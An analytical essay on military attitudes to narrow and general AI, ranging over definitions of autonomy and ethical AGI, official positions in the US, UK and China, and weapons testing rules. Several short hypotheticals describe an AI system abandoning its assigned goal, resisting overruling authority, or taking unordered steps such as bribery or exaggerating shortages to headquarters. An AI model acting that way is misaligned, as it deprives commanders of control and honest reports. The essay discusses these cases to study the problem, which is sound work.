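# Military interest in narrow and general AI, and whether military funding is compatible with building ethical AGI

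## What narrow AI, general AI and ethical AGI mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, write paperwork and guide weapons. For years defence officials, especially in the United States, said they wanted narrow AI, which does a set task in a way its users can predict. They did not want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle a wide range of problems and which some of them pictured as a machine that might choose its own goals. Some researchers who hoped to build ethical AGI also wanted to keep their distance from the military, arguing that nobody could build it with military money.

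Both positions date from a time when general systems barely existed. As of December 2026, militaries widely use general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Whether either position still holds depends a good deal on what its supporters meant by "general", "autonomous" and "ethical".

### Narrow and general

By 2002, Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, was distinguishing narrow AI from AGI in roughly the way most of this debate has since. A narrow AI program is written to solve one kind of problem that people have defined in advance. An AGI system is meant to solve many kinds of problem, including new kinds, without a person having to spell out each new problem or rebuild the system for it. A route planner for supply trucks is narrow AI, while a system that could plan the routes, learn to read the maintenance logs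 and then work out why the trucks keep breaking down would be partway to AGI.

On this account, generality comes in degrees. People have far more of it than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet much of human intelligence is specialised for taking in visual scenes or dealing with other people. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. An official who rules out "general AI" therefore hasn't specified how broad a system can be.

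Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in response to a request for a better title. Goertzel was not especially fond of it. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that implied everyone else's work was "weak", and philosophers already used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds.

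Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is about arms races, and it defines the phrase as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be conscious or have any ability that their job does not require. The definition does not include choosing goals. Gubrud feared instead a fully automated war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance".

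### Breadth, autonomy and goal-setting

Describing general AI as a machine with its own agenda conflates three properties. Breadth of ability is the range of problems a system can handle. Autonomy is acting without a person approving each step. Goal-setting is choosing or changing one's own aims, as opposed to choosing how to achieve an aim somebody else supplied. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, included goal-setting in his definition of general AI, and many people outside government do the same.

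*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 5 on four separate scales: autonomy, effect on their surroundings, complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Effect on surroundings | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
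| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, so greater autonomy clearly doesn't require greater generality. The two researchers based the scores on judgement rather than measurement, but it is hard to see how anyone would reverse these rankings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have more trouble with goal-setting. They include it only at level 5 of goal complexity, where an agent can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". The same level includes interpreting vague instructions, which any competent staff officer does routinely and which is very different from choosing one's own war aims. They also write that more general agents pursue "self-set objectives", although none of their levels of generality requires it. Since they mixed these properties despite setting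 out to separate them, it is not surprising that officials speaking without preparation did too.

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its policy on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the particular targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The same missile can be either. If a crew fires it at a particular formation of tanks and leaves it to home in on one of them, it is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the formation. If the crew sends it to find any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because the department does not count a type of target as a specific group. According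 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. In both cases, the missile can do very few kinds of task and does not set its own goals.

That vocabulary may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the new definition cover the software that picks targets and commands drones as well as the drones themselves. A program with no warhead could then count as an autonomous weapon.

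A chess program is simpler because it has one aim, to win, which its programmers fixed, and it chooses every move itself. AlphaGo, the most similar system in the table, has the lowest generality score of the four, yet it beat the best human Go players. Skill therefore differs from breadth, though people can use "advanced AI" loosely to mean either.

A language model that drafts staff papers shows the opposite pattern. It is broad enough to write about fuel, weather, treaty law or the enemy's railways, but its draft has no effect until an officer reads it and acts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) asks writers on military AI to state whether a system advises, recommends or carries out decisions. This is sensible because the same model can change roles without becoming any broader, for example when somebody connects it to the software that sends orders.

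In the last case, which is hypothetical, an army sets a system to keep a brigade supplied, and after a year of reading casualty reports the system concludes that it should be shortening the war instead. That would be goal-setting in the full sense. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that engineers call a machine autonomous when it pursues a fixed purpose without human guidance, whereas philosophers since Kant have reserved the word for an agent that chooses its own purpose. A weapon that is autonomous in the engineers' sense has its purpose fixed before launch.

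Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well come to change its final goal, and so could be autonomous in Kant's sense. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought otherwise. They reason that a rational agent will keep its goal because it judges every option by that goal, and by that standard giving it up nearly always looks like a mistake. Totschnig thinks this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. The claim is only that such a change is possible, not that anyone can build such an AI now. If it is right, breadth and goal-setting are distinct ideas but may occur together in practice, because a broad enough AI could come to set its own goals. This is the best argument for treating the two together, as the officials do.

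*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy without considering where an agent's goals come from. It counts an agent as autonomous only when nobody keeps authority over it. Under this definition, a supply system that strayed from its brigade's goals would still be a delegate as long as the brigade had the authority to overrule it, and a machine faithfully pursuing its builder's aims would become autonomous once the builder gave up that authority. This test may be more useful to a commander than one based on the origin of goals, but it leaves open whether the authority would work in practice against a system that had reasons to resist.

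The general-purpose models of late 2026 are broader than anything in the table. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is worded, they probably rate a 4 for generality, the level for most kinds of human cognitive work. Their autonomy depends on how people set them up. It is low when a model answers questions in a chat window and high when it works through a long software task as an agent. They handle vague instructions well and invent their own intermediate steps, but in ordinary use the overall aim still comes from the user or the company that trained the model. Training can also leave a model with inclinations that nobody intended. This is not quite the same as the model choosing its aims, though the difference might not matter to the people affected. On Goertzel's sliding scale these models are well toward the general end, but in normal use they are not the self-directed machines that officials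 said they did not want.

### What would make an AGI ethical

An ethical AGI is one that its makers intend to act rightly. People have used the phrase for at least three kinds of system: one bound by fixed rules, one with moral judgement of its own, and one that stays under legitimate human control, so that the people who direct it are mainly responsible for its ethics.

Suppose a headquarters orders an AGI to strike a warehouse that intelligence officers have listed as an ammunition store. Shortly before the strike, a drone's camera shows families carrying bedding into the building.

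The rule-bound system checks the order against its list of rules. If a rule forbids strikes expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians, and the system's estimate is above that number, it refuses. But it fires if the only relevant rule protects buildings on a no-strike register and nobody has registered the warehouse. How well it behaves depends on how well the people who wrote the rules foresaw such cases.

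A system with its own moral judgement weighs the families against whatever the ammunition would do at the front, and may refuse even when a military lawyer has cleared the strike. It may also refuse to hit an empty warehouse because it thinks the war unjust. Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term from about 2001 for an AI designed to be and remain benevolent as it grows more capable, is closest to this reading. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) sets out an argument that often goes with it, that if a rational agent never changes its goal, its designers must work out how to write friendliness into its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes. They would have to get that right at the start, and even that might not be enough if Totschnig is correct about changing goals.

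The system under legitimate control tells the commander that families are in the warehouse and waits. If the commander has the authority to confirm a lawful strike and does so, it fires. It would refuse the same order from a colonel during a coup, even if the warehouse were empty, because the colonel has no right to give it.

Official US language comes closest to defining ethical AI as AI that humans control. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises NSPM-11 as calling for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", for autonomous weapons that respect the chain of command, and for commanders who remain personally accountable. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Congressional Research Service notes that if a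 weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and place, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires it to break off or seek the operator's input. None of these statements calls for a machine with its own conscience. An opponent of military funding may dispute whether a given chain of command is legitimate, so two people can both ask for an AGI "under legitimate human control" and disagree about which orders it should obey.

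### How a military pays

The phrase "military money" is about as loose as "ethical AGI". With a basic research grant, a defence agency typically pays a university group to study a question without a particular product in mind, and the group usually publishes its findings. With an applied development contract, the military names a need and pays a company or laboratory to meet it. For example, CSIS reports that the US Army gave Lockheed Martin and Anduril prototype contracts for its Next Generation Command and Control program, launched in July 2025. US budget officials label basic research 6.1, applied research toward a recognised military need 6.2, and advanced technology development, in which teams build and test prototypes, 6.3.

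Strictly, military funding means grants and development contracts, while procurement means buying products that already exist. An army that subscribes to a commercial language model has paid for none of the research that went into it. The distinction is not always clear, however. The Marine Corps holds a licence for the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, but Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017.

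Grants and licence fees also differ in timing. A company may receive a grant before anyone knows what the system will be or has decided any of its aims, whereas it receives a licence fee after it has trained the model and settled most of its behaviour. A large enough customer, however, also helps pay for the next model.

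## Why defence officials said they wanted narrow systems

The fullest early case for narrow AI is JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which went to the Pentagon in January 2017. JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, mostly on sensitive technical subjects. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored the study, which was meant to recommend where the department should invest in AI.

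The JASON panel defined AGI as machines that could do any task a human might do. It concluded that they were "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission", as quoted in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. Few researchers worked on AGI, it had little funding, and the panel thought futurists and science fiction writers gave it more attention than its results deserved. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was advancing fast. But the panel saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, and it did not count AlphaGo's victories as a breakthrough in general thinking. It advised the Pentagon to keep AGI spending "modest" and to give significant support to AI that helps people do their own jobs better.

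JASON's advice was mostly about timing. It thought it self-evident that significant advances in AGI would matter to defence, and it still recommended a small research portfolio. The panel looked only at unclassified basic research, heard mainly from academics, and received no briefing on weapons or other systems that the Pentagon was developing. Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the study, told Motherboard that JASON's reports are influential but do not set policy.

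JASON also used "general" in two ways. It defined AGI by breadth, but when it discussed weapons it described the autonomy of an AGI as "the ability to set independent goals or intent", in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The panel wrote that existing weapons with some autonomy were not even a small step towards AGI by that standard, because they followed rules, possibly complicated ones, in response to their sensors. It warned that the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" might add to the public's confusion.

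### Bob Work's missile

Work illustrated the case for narrow systems in an October 2018 speech at a conference run by the software company SAP NS2. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says*, he described a missile that spots an enemy tank formation, works out which one is the command tank and picks the most lethal way to attack it. Work called this "a totally autonomous weapon" and approved of it because it would do what its users asked and would not decide on its own to shoot down an aeroplane. A general AI system, by contrast, "sets its own goals and can change them", and Work said nobody in the department was proposing weapons like that.

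Work was therefore not objecting to autonomy. The missile finds the formation for itself, which would make it autonomous under both the Pentagon's directive and Work's own description. He was not quite objecting to breadth either. He wanted narrow systems that could compose courses of action for "the tasks that the machine is given" and then choose among them. A system that could do this for any task a commander gave it would fit that description, although Goertzel would call it well on the way to general. Work's remarks to the audience were also about weapons, and he did not reject broad systems for office work such as drafting reports.

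Between them, Work, JASON and their counterparts abroad gave five reasons for preferring narrow AI: systems should keep to the goals commanders set, a person must be able to answer for the result, missions require particular tasks, AGI seemed far off, and money should go to systems that forces could field soon. Speakers tended not to distinguish these reasons, which made the case against general AI look more unified than it was.

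### Keeping the goals with commanders

Suppose an army uses one system to plan river crossings, rewrite maintenance manuals and look for patterns in fuel thefts, and officers choose every task. The system is far broader than Work's missile, but it does not set its own goals, so his objection does not apply to it. His claim about general AI is true only if broad systems also set their own goals.

In *Artificial General Intelligence in 5 Not-So-Easy Steps*, Phoenix (2023), a US Army captain writing in an army logistics magazine, argued that a machine able to cope with novelty would have a will of its own: "Imagine a machine not feeling like turning on." The argument started from what psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Most people prefer $60 in six months to $30 in three, but take $30 now over $60 in three months. Phoenix argued that this conflict between short-term and long-term wants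 pushes people to revise their beliefs when something unexpected happens, and that a machine would need the same conflict to cope with novelty. The argument is ingenious, but language models have become much broader since 2023 without anyone deliberately building this trait into them, which counts against it.

A better defence of Work recasts his worry as one about how much a "task" leaves open and what the system has permission to touch. The missile has few means to choose from, such as which tank to hit and how to hit it. A broad system told to secure a town before winter might consider bribing the mayor, cutting off the electricity or exaggerating a shortage to get more trucks from headquarters. Each would serve the commander's goal, but the commander ordered none of them and might be appalled by some. Tighter orders and fewer permissions would reduce the worry, but would also give up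 some of the benefit of having a broad system.

British officials drew a similar line. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous weapon partly as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and said it had no plans to develop one. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from a British group that campaigns on weapons, objected that no such machine was feasible in the foreseeable future. The definition let Britain sound restrained while remaining free to build increasingly autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee asked the ministry to bring its definition into line with other countries', and ministers refused. The capability it describes now seems less remote, because language models appear to handle loosely worded instructions fairly well.

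In a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, China (2022) proposed banning weapons with five traits: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve. An evolving weapon, as the paper defines it, learns from its environment until its functions and capabilities exceed what people expected. Only this trait concerns breadth, and the objection is to unexpected growth. China would accept highly autonomous weapons as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. According to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, a weapon must have all five traits to fall under the ban. The ban would therefore not cover a lethal machine that chose its own targets and kept learning, provided its crew could switch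 it off.

All three governments rejected a kind of machine that nobody was offering to sell them. Their statements may still have been sincere, because commanders have good reason to want weapons that stay on the job they were given. But the statements committed the governments to very little, and no government ruled out a system merely because it could do many things.

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) defines AGI as AI with "an autonomous consciousness" and an innovative ability like that of the human brain. Gubrud's definition did not require consciousness. An officer who thinks of AGI as conscious has reasons for caution that are unrelated to the range of tasks it can perform.

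### Having someone to answer for the result

JASON called the difficulty of checking modern AI "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially in lethal systems, which raise questions of liability and accountability. Engineers had not systematically dealt with reliability, ease of debugging or resistance to attack. Deep neural networks were so intricate that people had little intuition for how they would fail.

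JASON was describing the AI that the Pentagon did want. Even a narrow system, such as a neural network that only picks out missile launchers in photographs, may mistake a bus for a launcher in a way nobody can explain, and somebody still has to answer for the strike. Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), from the British government's defence laboratory, IBM and the Defence Academy, raised the same difficulty for Britain in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that a wrong decision in combat carries "high regret", so commanders need a great deal of trust in any AI that makes combat decisions, and need to be able to interpret it. They listed this as an open research question for military AI in general.

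Chinese authors often made this point. An article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), said on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", partly to ensure accountability, DT Next reported. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association asked whether the manufacturer or the user should be held responsible for the damage a weapon causes if the weapon itself cannot be. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese scientists had given an "AI commander" supreme command in large computer war games, but confined it to a laboratory at the National Defence University because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

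Some of this may be for show, but writing meant for other specialists also contains evidence of real concern. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looks closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of which were by people affiliated with the PLA. Many of the experts feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on China's own troops, and they worried that the PLA's testing was not rigorous enough. Bresnick does not claim that these experts influence policy, and notes that censorship may have shaped what they published. Even so, they had little professional incentive to invent weaknesses in their own armed forces.

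Accountability is a strong reason not to let a machine set its own goals. If a machine chose the aim of an attack, its commander could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it. Accountability is a weaker reason to avoid broad systems, but still a reason, because an officer can use one in ways that the people who approved it never considered. The officer has fewer chances to do that with a network built to spot launchers.

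### Getting a particular task done

An army that wants to find launchers in satellite photographs has no obvious need for a general system. Pearson and his co-authors advised British defence to begin with clearly defined uses for which the algorithms were mature and the data already existed. Colonel Isaac Faber, director of the US Army's AI integration centre, expressed a similar view at a conference in October 2024. He described AI as an academic field whose researchers were trying to build a "general purpose thinking machine", and said the Pentagon cared about the useful things they produced along the way, such as image recognition. The Washington Times (2024) opened its report by presenting the thinking machine as one of the Army's own research aims, but Faber, as quoted, attributed that aim to the researchers.

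Of the five reasons, this one bears most directly on how broad a system should be, since it implies that breadth beyond the task is wasted. It is weaker than it looks, because wars keep producing tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Pearson and colleagues themselves wanted AI that could work in new settings with very little training data, connect operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and hold up against an enemy trying to deceive it. They also warned against always keeping to neatly framed problems. Phoenix criticised existing AI for failing at many jobs, particularly novel ones, which makes little sense as a criticism if an army needs only narrow tools.

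A commander can give a single task to a broad system as easily as to a narrow one. The narrow system is preferable if it does the job better, costs less or is easier to check. In 2018 no broad system could do most of these jobs, so officials rarely had to choose between the two. Much of their argument that specific tasks called for narrow systems therefore depended on broad systems being immature.

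### A distant prospect and a limited budget

Nearly everyone in this debate expected AGI to take a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported to members of Congress that experts generally put it many decades away. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, suggested limiting discussion of AI and international relations to known technology. A year after ChatGPT appeared, Phoenix thought AGI only slightly more realistic than medieval alchemy.

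*Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a UK Ministry of Defence paper on how people and machines might fight together up to 2035, covers only "the era of narrow AI", which the ministry expected to last for some time. It defines AGI by breadth, much as Goertzel did, and does not mention goals. It also states that its assumptions and deductions would no longer be valid if AGI came near, which is a clearer limit than most official documents on the subject give.

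The general-purpose models of late 2026 are broad enough that that condition looks close to being met, if it hasn't been already. "Many decades" was a reasonable summary of expert opinion in 2019, but it is no longer a reason to ignore general systems.

Officials preferred to spend on what forces could field soon partly because earlier promises of general AI had failed. *Artificial Intelligence* (Griesmyer, 2018), a monograph by a US Army major at the army's staff college, traced how researchers since the 1950s had promised machines with human-like general intelligence, attracted money and then disappointed their backers. Backers withdrew funding and progress slowed. Griesmyer feared that another round of inflated hopes would give Russia and China the advantage over the United States. The UK Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser described AI as "no more than architecture, data and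 algorithms", and Pearson and his co-authors explained that the bluntness was deliberate, because overselling AI might cause confidence in it to collapse. The sums were also fairly small at the time. The Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI rose from just over $600 million in the 2016 financial year to $927 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The UK ministry observed in 2018 that several American and Chinese companies each spent more on AI and robotics research than the whole US government spent on research in mathematics, robotics and computer science.

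This reason applies equally to narrow and general systems. An official who pays for whatever will work next year will avoid general AI while it doesn't work and buy it once it does. By the time Faber spoke in 2024, this was already happening. At the same conference, Collen Roller of the Air Force Research Laboratory described NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Roller said senior leaders worried that it would make things up, while users mostly gave it tedious work. It was a general-purpose model that had come into use because it was useful for small jobs.

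### Dissent in the armed forces

Some people who served in or worked for the military did not want to leave general intelligence to others. In 2018 Paul Yaworsky of the Air Force Research Laboratory published a paper proposing a model for general intelligence (Mind Matters, 2018). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was meanwhile running AI Next, a $2 billion campaign that included work on systems able to adapt quickly to unexpected situations, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*. An article on the British military discussion site Wavell Room (2021) predicted a race for general AI between Silicon Valley and China and urged more work on machine ethics before anyone won it.

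In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Chinese navy's newspaper, Zhang (2024) told sailors to reject both contempt for military AI and the belief that it could do everything. Zhang expected intelligent weapons to change human-centred control completely, but maintained that soldiers and ordinary people would still decide the outcome of wars. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found a similar mix of views in more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles. Contributors expected large advantages from AI but also acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and enemy interference.

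A sharper break came on 21 January 2025, when *PLA Daily* gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Both men taught or worked at the National Defence University's College of Joint Operations, and Hu, who had been a major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. *Reflections* argued that the military must treat AGI as a priority. Rong and Hu acknowledged that AGI would be unpredictable and opaque, and that people might be unable to control something more intelligent than themselves. They wrote that AGI would deter enemies much less if commanders withheld the authority to fire, but that granting it would mean entrusting human lives to a machine. They concluded that AI must stay under human control, but saw its dangers as a reason to study it harder and to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy who had it.

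One article is limited evidence. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so some Western analysts have seen a drive for AGI in documents about ordinary industrial adoption. This article fairly clearly means AGI, because it spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English abbreviation. But its translator found no visible follow-up. Over the next year or so, PLA writers turned to practical matters such as procurement and how to deploy models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

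American advisers' views of AGI were changing too. In 2017 JASON had advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on it. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" and give a significant advantage to whoever developed it first, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

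## How military training and equipment testing demand predictability

The officials' preference for narrow AI fits much older military habits. Armies train soldiers so that others can count on what they will do, and they test equipment before anyone's life depends on it. But soldiers are far more general than any missile, and no army tries to predict everything they do. It helps to know what an army is trying to predict before asking whether a machine is predictable enough.

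### Predictable, reliable, controllable, obedient

Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what a system or a soldier will do in given conditions. People discussing military AI often confuse it with reliability, controllability and obedience. A good weapon would have all four, but each can exist without the others.

Predictability, reliability, controllability and obedience are different properties, and a system or a soldier can have one without the others. A faulty drone that always turns left after launch and flies into the sea, whatever its operator signals, is predictable but has none of the other three. An interceptor might be reliable because it nearly always brings down its targets, even though nobody can foresee which incoming aircraft it will attack first, call it back after launch or make it follow a list of priorities. A robot truck that ignores its route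 and wanders at random is still controllable if a soldier can cut the engine at any moment. A recruit who misreads maps, panics without warning and has lost the radio is still obedient if he or she tries to carry out every order.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines some of these terms for US agencies. Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Steerability, the closest of the four to obedience, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum does not define predictability. A commander whose system met all four standards would know that it usually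 worked and that somebody could correct it, but might still be surprised by how it did a job.

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, separates the consistency of a system's technical performance from people's ability to anticipate its actions in a real operation. An autonomous system may perform consistently and still be hard to anticipate, because people send it into situations whose details they don't know. For example, a drone searching a valley for a tank will fly a route that nobody chose, because its crew doesn't know where the tank is. Anticipating a system's actions is also different from understanding them, since a crew with long experience of a drone may be able to foresee what it will do without being able to explain why.

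Someone who asks for a "predictable" weapon could mean several things, some harder to provide than others. The crew might want to foresee the result, which is a destroyed tank, or the method, meaning the route and the moment of attack. Or it might care mostly about limits, such as the drone staying in the valley and leaving the farm vehicles alone.

### What drill and procedure are for

Drill makes particular actions almost automatic. Dutch drill books of the early seventeenth century broke loading and firing a musket into dozens of postures, so that a frightened man could go through them in the same order as the man beside him. Soldiers now practise clearing a jammed rifle or reacting to an ambush for much the same reason. People who struggle to think because of fear or exhaustion can often still do what they have repeated hundreds of times.

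Much of the benefit of soldiers' predictability goes to the people working with them. A machine gunner can fire close in front of advancing infantry only if the gunner knows where the infantry will be and when they will stop. In this case the army wants to predict how the infantry will advance, including their movements and timing.

Standard procedures let people who have never met predict what each other will do. NATO forces request casualty evacuation in a fixed nine-line format that begins with the pickup site. A helicopter crew from another country knows what is coming next, even over a bad radio, and can tell when something is missing. The format works because everyone uses it, whether or not they like it or think it is the best one possible.

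Rules of engagement are orders that mostly limit when, where and against whom troops may use force. At a checkpoint, for example, the rules might allow soldiers to fire at a car only after it has passed the warning signs and ignored a warning shot, unless the soldiers are already under attack. The commander, and a government anxious to avoid a wider war, can then expect the soldiers not to shoot at a driver just for being drunk or lost, even though the commander cannot foresee whether they will fire at anyone that night.

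Predictability can also help the enemy. A patrol that takes the same road at the same hour is easy for its headquarters to find, but also easy to ambush. Sensible commanders therefore vary the road and the hour but keep the radio procedure the same, so that the patrol stays predictable to its own side. A machine is similarly vulnerable if an enemy can learn its patterns of behavior by watching it.

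### Mission command and the duty to refuse

Soldiers are an imperfect model for a narrow machine because military training involves more than drill. Many armies also teach mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. The United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all profess it, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command, though armies differ considerably in how far they practise it.

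A company might be ordered to hold a bridge so that a brigade can cross at dawn. During the night, its scouts find enemy tanks using a ford upstream. If the company knew only that it had to hold the bridge, it might stay where it was, but if it knew why, it would probably move some of its anti-tank weapons to the ford. The brigade commander would not have foreseen the move and might not hear of it until morning, but could still count on the company to protect the crossing.

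This freedom depends on extensive preparation. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues describe, mission command requires the commander's intent, a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Including method is slightly awkward, since the same doctrine sums up its principle as "what not how". Commanders also assign roles, set constraints and follow progress. Their trust in a subordinate depends on the subordinate's competence at the task, and the subordinate's initiative has to be "disciplined". A captain can leave most instructions out of an order because the lieutenant already knows the procedures, so drill and mission command support each other more than they conflict.

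The duty to refuse certain orders sets another limit on obedience. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime cannot plead superior orders if the order was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always are. US military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley led one of the American platoons that killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968. He said in his defence that he was following a captain's orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. Some of his soldiers had refused to shoot.

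Commanders can predict these refusals because the law defines them in advance. They can expect soldiers to follow lawful orders and should expect them to refuse an order to commit a massacre. The exception is small because it covers only "manifestly" unlawful orders. A soldier who merely has doubts about an order may ask for clarification but generally has to obey or risk punishment, and dislike of a war is no defence. Refusals based on personal conscience are much harder for a commander to anticipate, which matters for the argument over ethical AGI.

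Armies want different kinds of predictability from people at different levels. When soldiers must coordinate to the second, armies want to foresee how each will carry out a task. Above that level, they want to know that soldiers will pursue the commander's purpose and stay within legal and tactical limits. They would rather not have to foresee every decision, because an officer who could do only what headquarters had predicted would be of little use once the radio failed.

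Hepworth and colleagues think that mission command could suit machines too. They argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. But they mark several principles of mission command as both applicable and inapplicable to machines, depending on the machine's function and its role beside people. The proposal is conceptual, and I would not rely much on the comparison of machines with lieutenants.

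A commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they went through the same training, and the lieutenant shares the danger and can face a court-martial. None of that is true of a machine, so a commander's reasons to trust it have to come mostly from testing.

### From a written requirement to approval

Before a weapon can be tested, somebody has to write down what it must do in a form that testers can check, which rules out instructions as vague as "destroy worthwhile targets". For Bob Work's missile, which finds a tank formation for itself and picks out the command tank, a usable requirement might be that it identifies the command tank in nine cases out of ten, within a square ten kilometres across, and attacks something other than a tank in fewer than 1 launch in 1,000.

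In the United States, the main rules for such a weapon are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles, that AI should be "reliable", calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Work's missile fits this easily, but a general-purpose model has no well-defined use until somebody decides what to do with it.

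Engineers then verify that the system meets its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. Developmental tests are meant to find faults while the design can still change. Operational tests put the weapon in conditions like those of war. The directive requires these tests to be realistic, to include an adaptive enemy using practical countermeasures, and to check for unanticipated emergent behaviour. For the missile, that could mean testing it with decoy tanks, smoke, jammed navigation and a column of buses.

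After a software change, testers have to look for new operating states (conditions such as searching or homing) and test each one. If the change affects how the system moves between states, the whole weapon may need operational testing again. According to the Congressional Research Service, this also applies to changes that come from machine learning. A missile that kept learning in service would therefore need repeated testing, which is a strong practical reason to stop it learning before it leaves the factory.

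The safety assessment follows Military Standard 882E, under which engineers list the hazards, rate the severity and likelihood of each, and then reduce the risk or have someone with authority accept it. Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive does not require zero failures, and it notes that a weapon that never engaged anything would not serve its purpose.

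Lawyers also review whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They cannot judge whether its use would be lawful unless they can predict, at least roughly, what it will do.

Approval comes in two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon after checking its design, its test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon is put into operational use, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it after checking test results and a completed legal review. Work's missile would need both approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment,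 and some systems that use only non-lethal force against equipment.

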